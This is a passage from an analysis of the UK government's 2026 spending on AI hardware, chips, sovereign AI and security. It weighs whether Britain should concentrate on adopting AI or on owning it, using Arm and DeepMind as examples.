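| British Business Bank money for a hardware investment fund | Up to £150 million |
| Developing and testing new chips | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security research | £18 million |

These add up to just over £1.1 billion, though £35 million of the skills money wasn't new. Two-thirds of the total is for one machine, which is due in 2030 and will join the AI Research Resource. The government has reserved £400 million of the machine's budget for new kinds of chip, including the £150 million for advance purchases. The Edinburgh supercomputer also has a budget of £750 million, but that is separate money.

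British companies won't necessarily win the rest of the chip orders, and American investors will manage part of the plan. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley firm, will lead the new investment fund and open its first office outside the United States in Britain. This is a reasonable way to get expertise Britain is short of, although Playground could also introduce its British companies to American buyers.

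Kendall's main economic argument was that 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market would bring Britain $50 billion, or about £36 billion. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's announcement of the plan, contains a much lower forecast from a study that DSIT commissioned. The study found that Britain's whole semiconductor industry earns £10.6 billion a year and should reach about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth is high. Kendall's figure is more than double that high-growth forecast, so it is best read as an aspiration.

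### From hardware to sovereignty

By September, SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* was describing a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan", including £750 million for a supercomputer and domestic chips. This is almost certainly the hardware plan under another name, so adding the two would count the same money twice. The new name reflects growing concern about who controls critical technology. MPs had warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for it, and Kendall had said in April that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power.

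Pressure for more spending grew that autumn. On 30 September, technology executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*), 40 times the size of the fund. In October, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, called for a national plan and warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The phrase is close to Clifford's "AI taker" from almost two years earlier.

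Healey announced a package of AI spending on 24 October, ahead of his Budget. It included another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, a 12% increase, along with money for chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre of excellence in Manchester (HM Treasury). Most of the package was for security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
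- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", with £25 million of that for British AI and security companies

These four come to £415 million, about seven times the new money for the fund. The biosecurity laboratory also shows how far Britain is from independence. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide it with up to £200 million in credits for their models, more than the government is spending on the whole biosecurity programme. The laboratory will benefit from having the best models, but will depend on two American companies to keep supplying them.

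The AI and Future of Work Unit and the AI Economics Institute, a new government body that studies AI's effects on the economy, may compete for the package's jobs research funding.

### Using AI or owning it

The case for concentrating on adoption is that most of the gains from a new technology go to the people who use it. A British accountancy firm can become more productive with an American model. Britain also can't outspend companies that put tens of billions of pounds a year into data centres. In a collection of essays published in November 2026, the British Chambers of Commerce argued that the race to adopt AI may matter more to Britain than the race to build it. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research company Evident, wrote in the collection that Britain should excel at applying AI instead of competing only to develop the largest models. The Startup Coalition also wants the government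 to back applications, where British companies already do well.

Several of the essays come from companies that sell AI or related services, including Google, Microsoft and ServiceNow, which have an interest in Britain buying their products. But the argument for adoption doesn't depend on them, because doubling the number of firms that use AI well would help far more people than owning 2% of a chip company.

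The case for ownership is that a country that has built its hospitals and businesses around an AI model has very little to bargain with if a foreign government restricts exports, or if the company that supplies the model raises its prices or withdraws it. Kendall wanted Britain to control a few things that other countries need, rather than make everything itself, so that cutting Britain off would hurt them too. Arm, the Cambridge company whose chip designs are in almost every smartphone, is the obvious example.

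This is a good argument for investing in chips but a weaker one for taking a small stake in a model developer. A British chip gives the country leverage only if foreign companies come to depend on it, so the purchases for the AI Research Resource will matter mainly if they lead to sales abroad. A British model would have to stay near the frontier to be a useful substitute, and that would cost far more than £560 million. The government could get some protection for emergencies more cheaply by keeping enough computing power in Britain to run open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are published.

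British ownership can also be temporary. The fund's website describes AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as "built here", but Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. SoftBank of Japan owns most of Arm. Ministers can block some foreign takeovers on national security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. But founders and private investors often want to sell, and regularly blocking sales would make British start-ups harder to fund.
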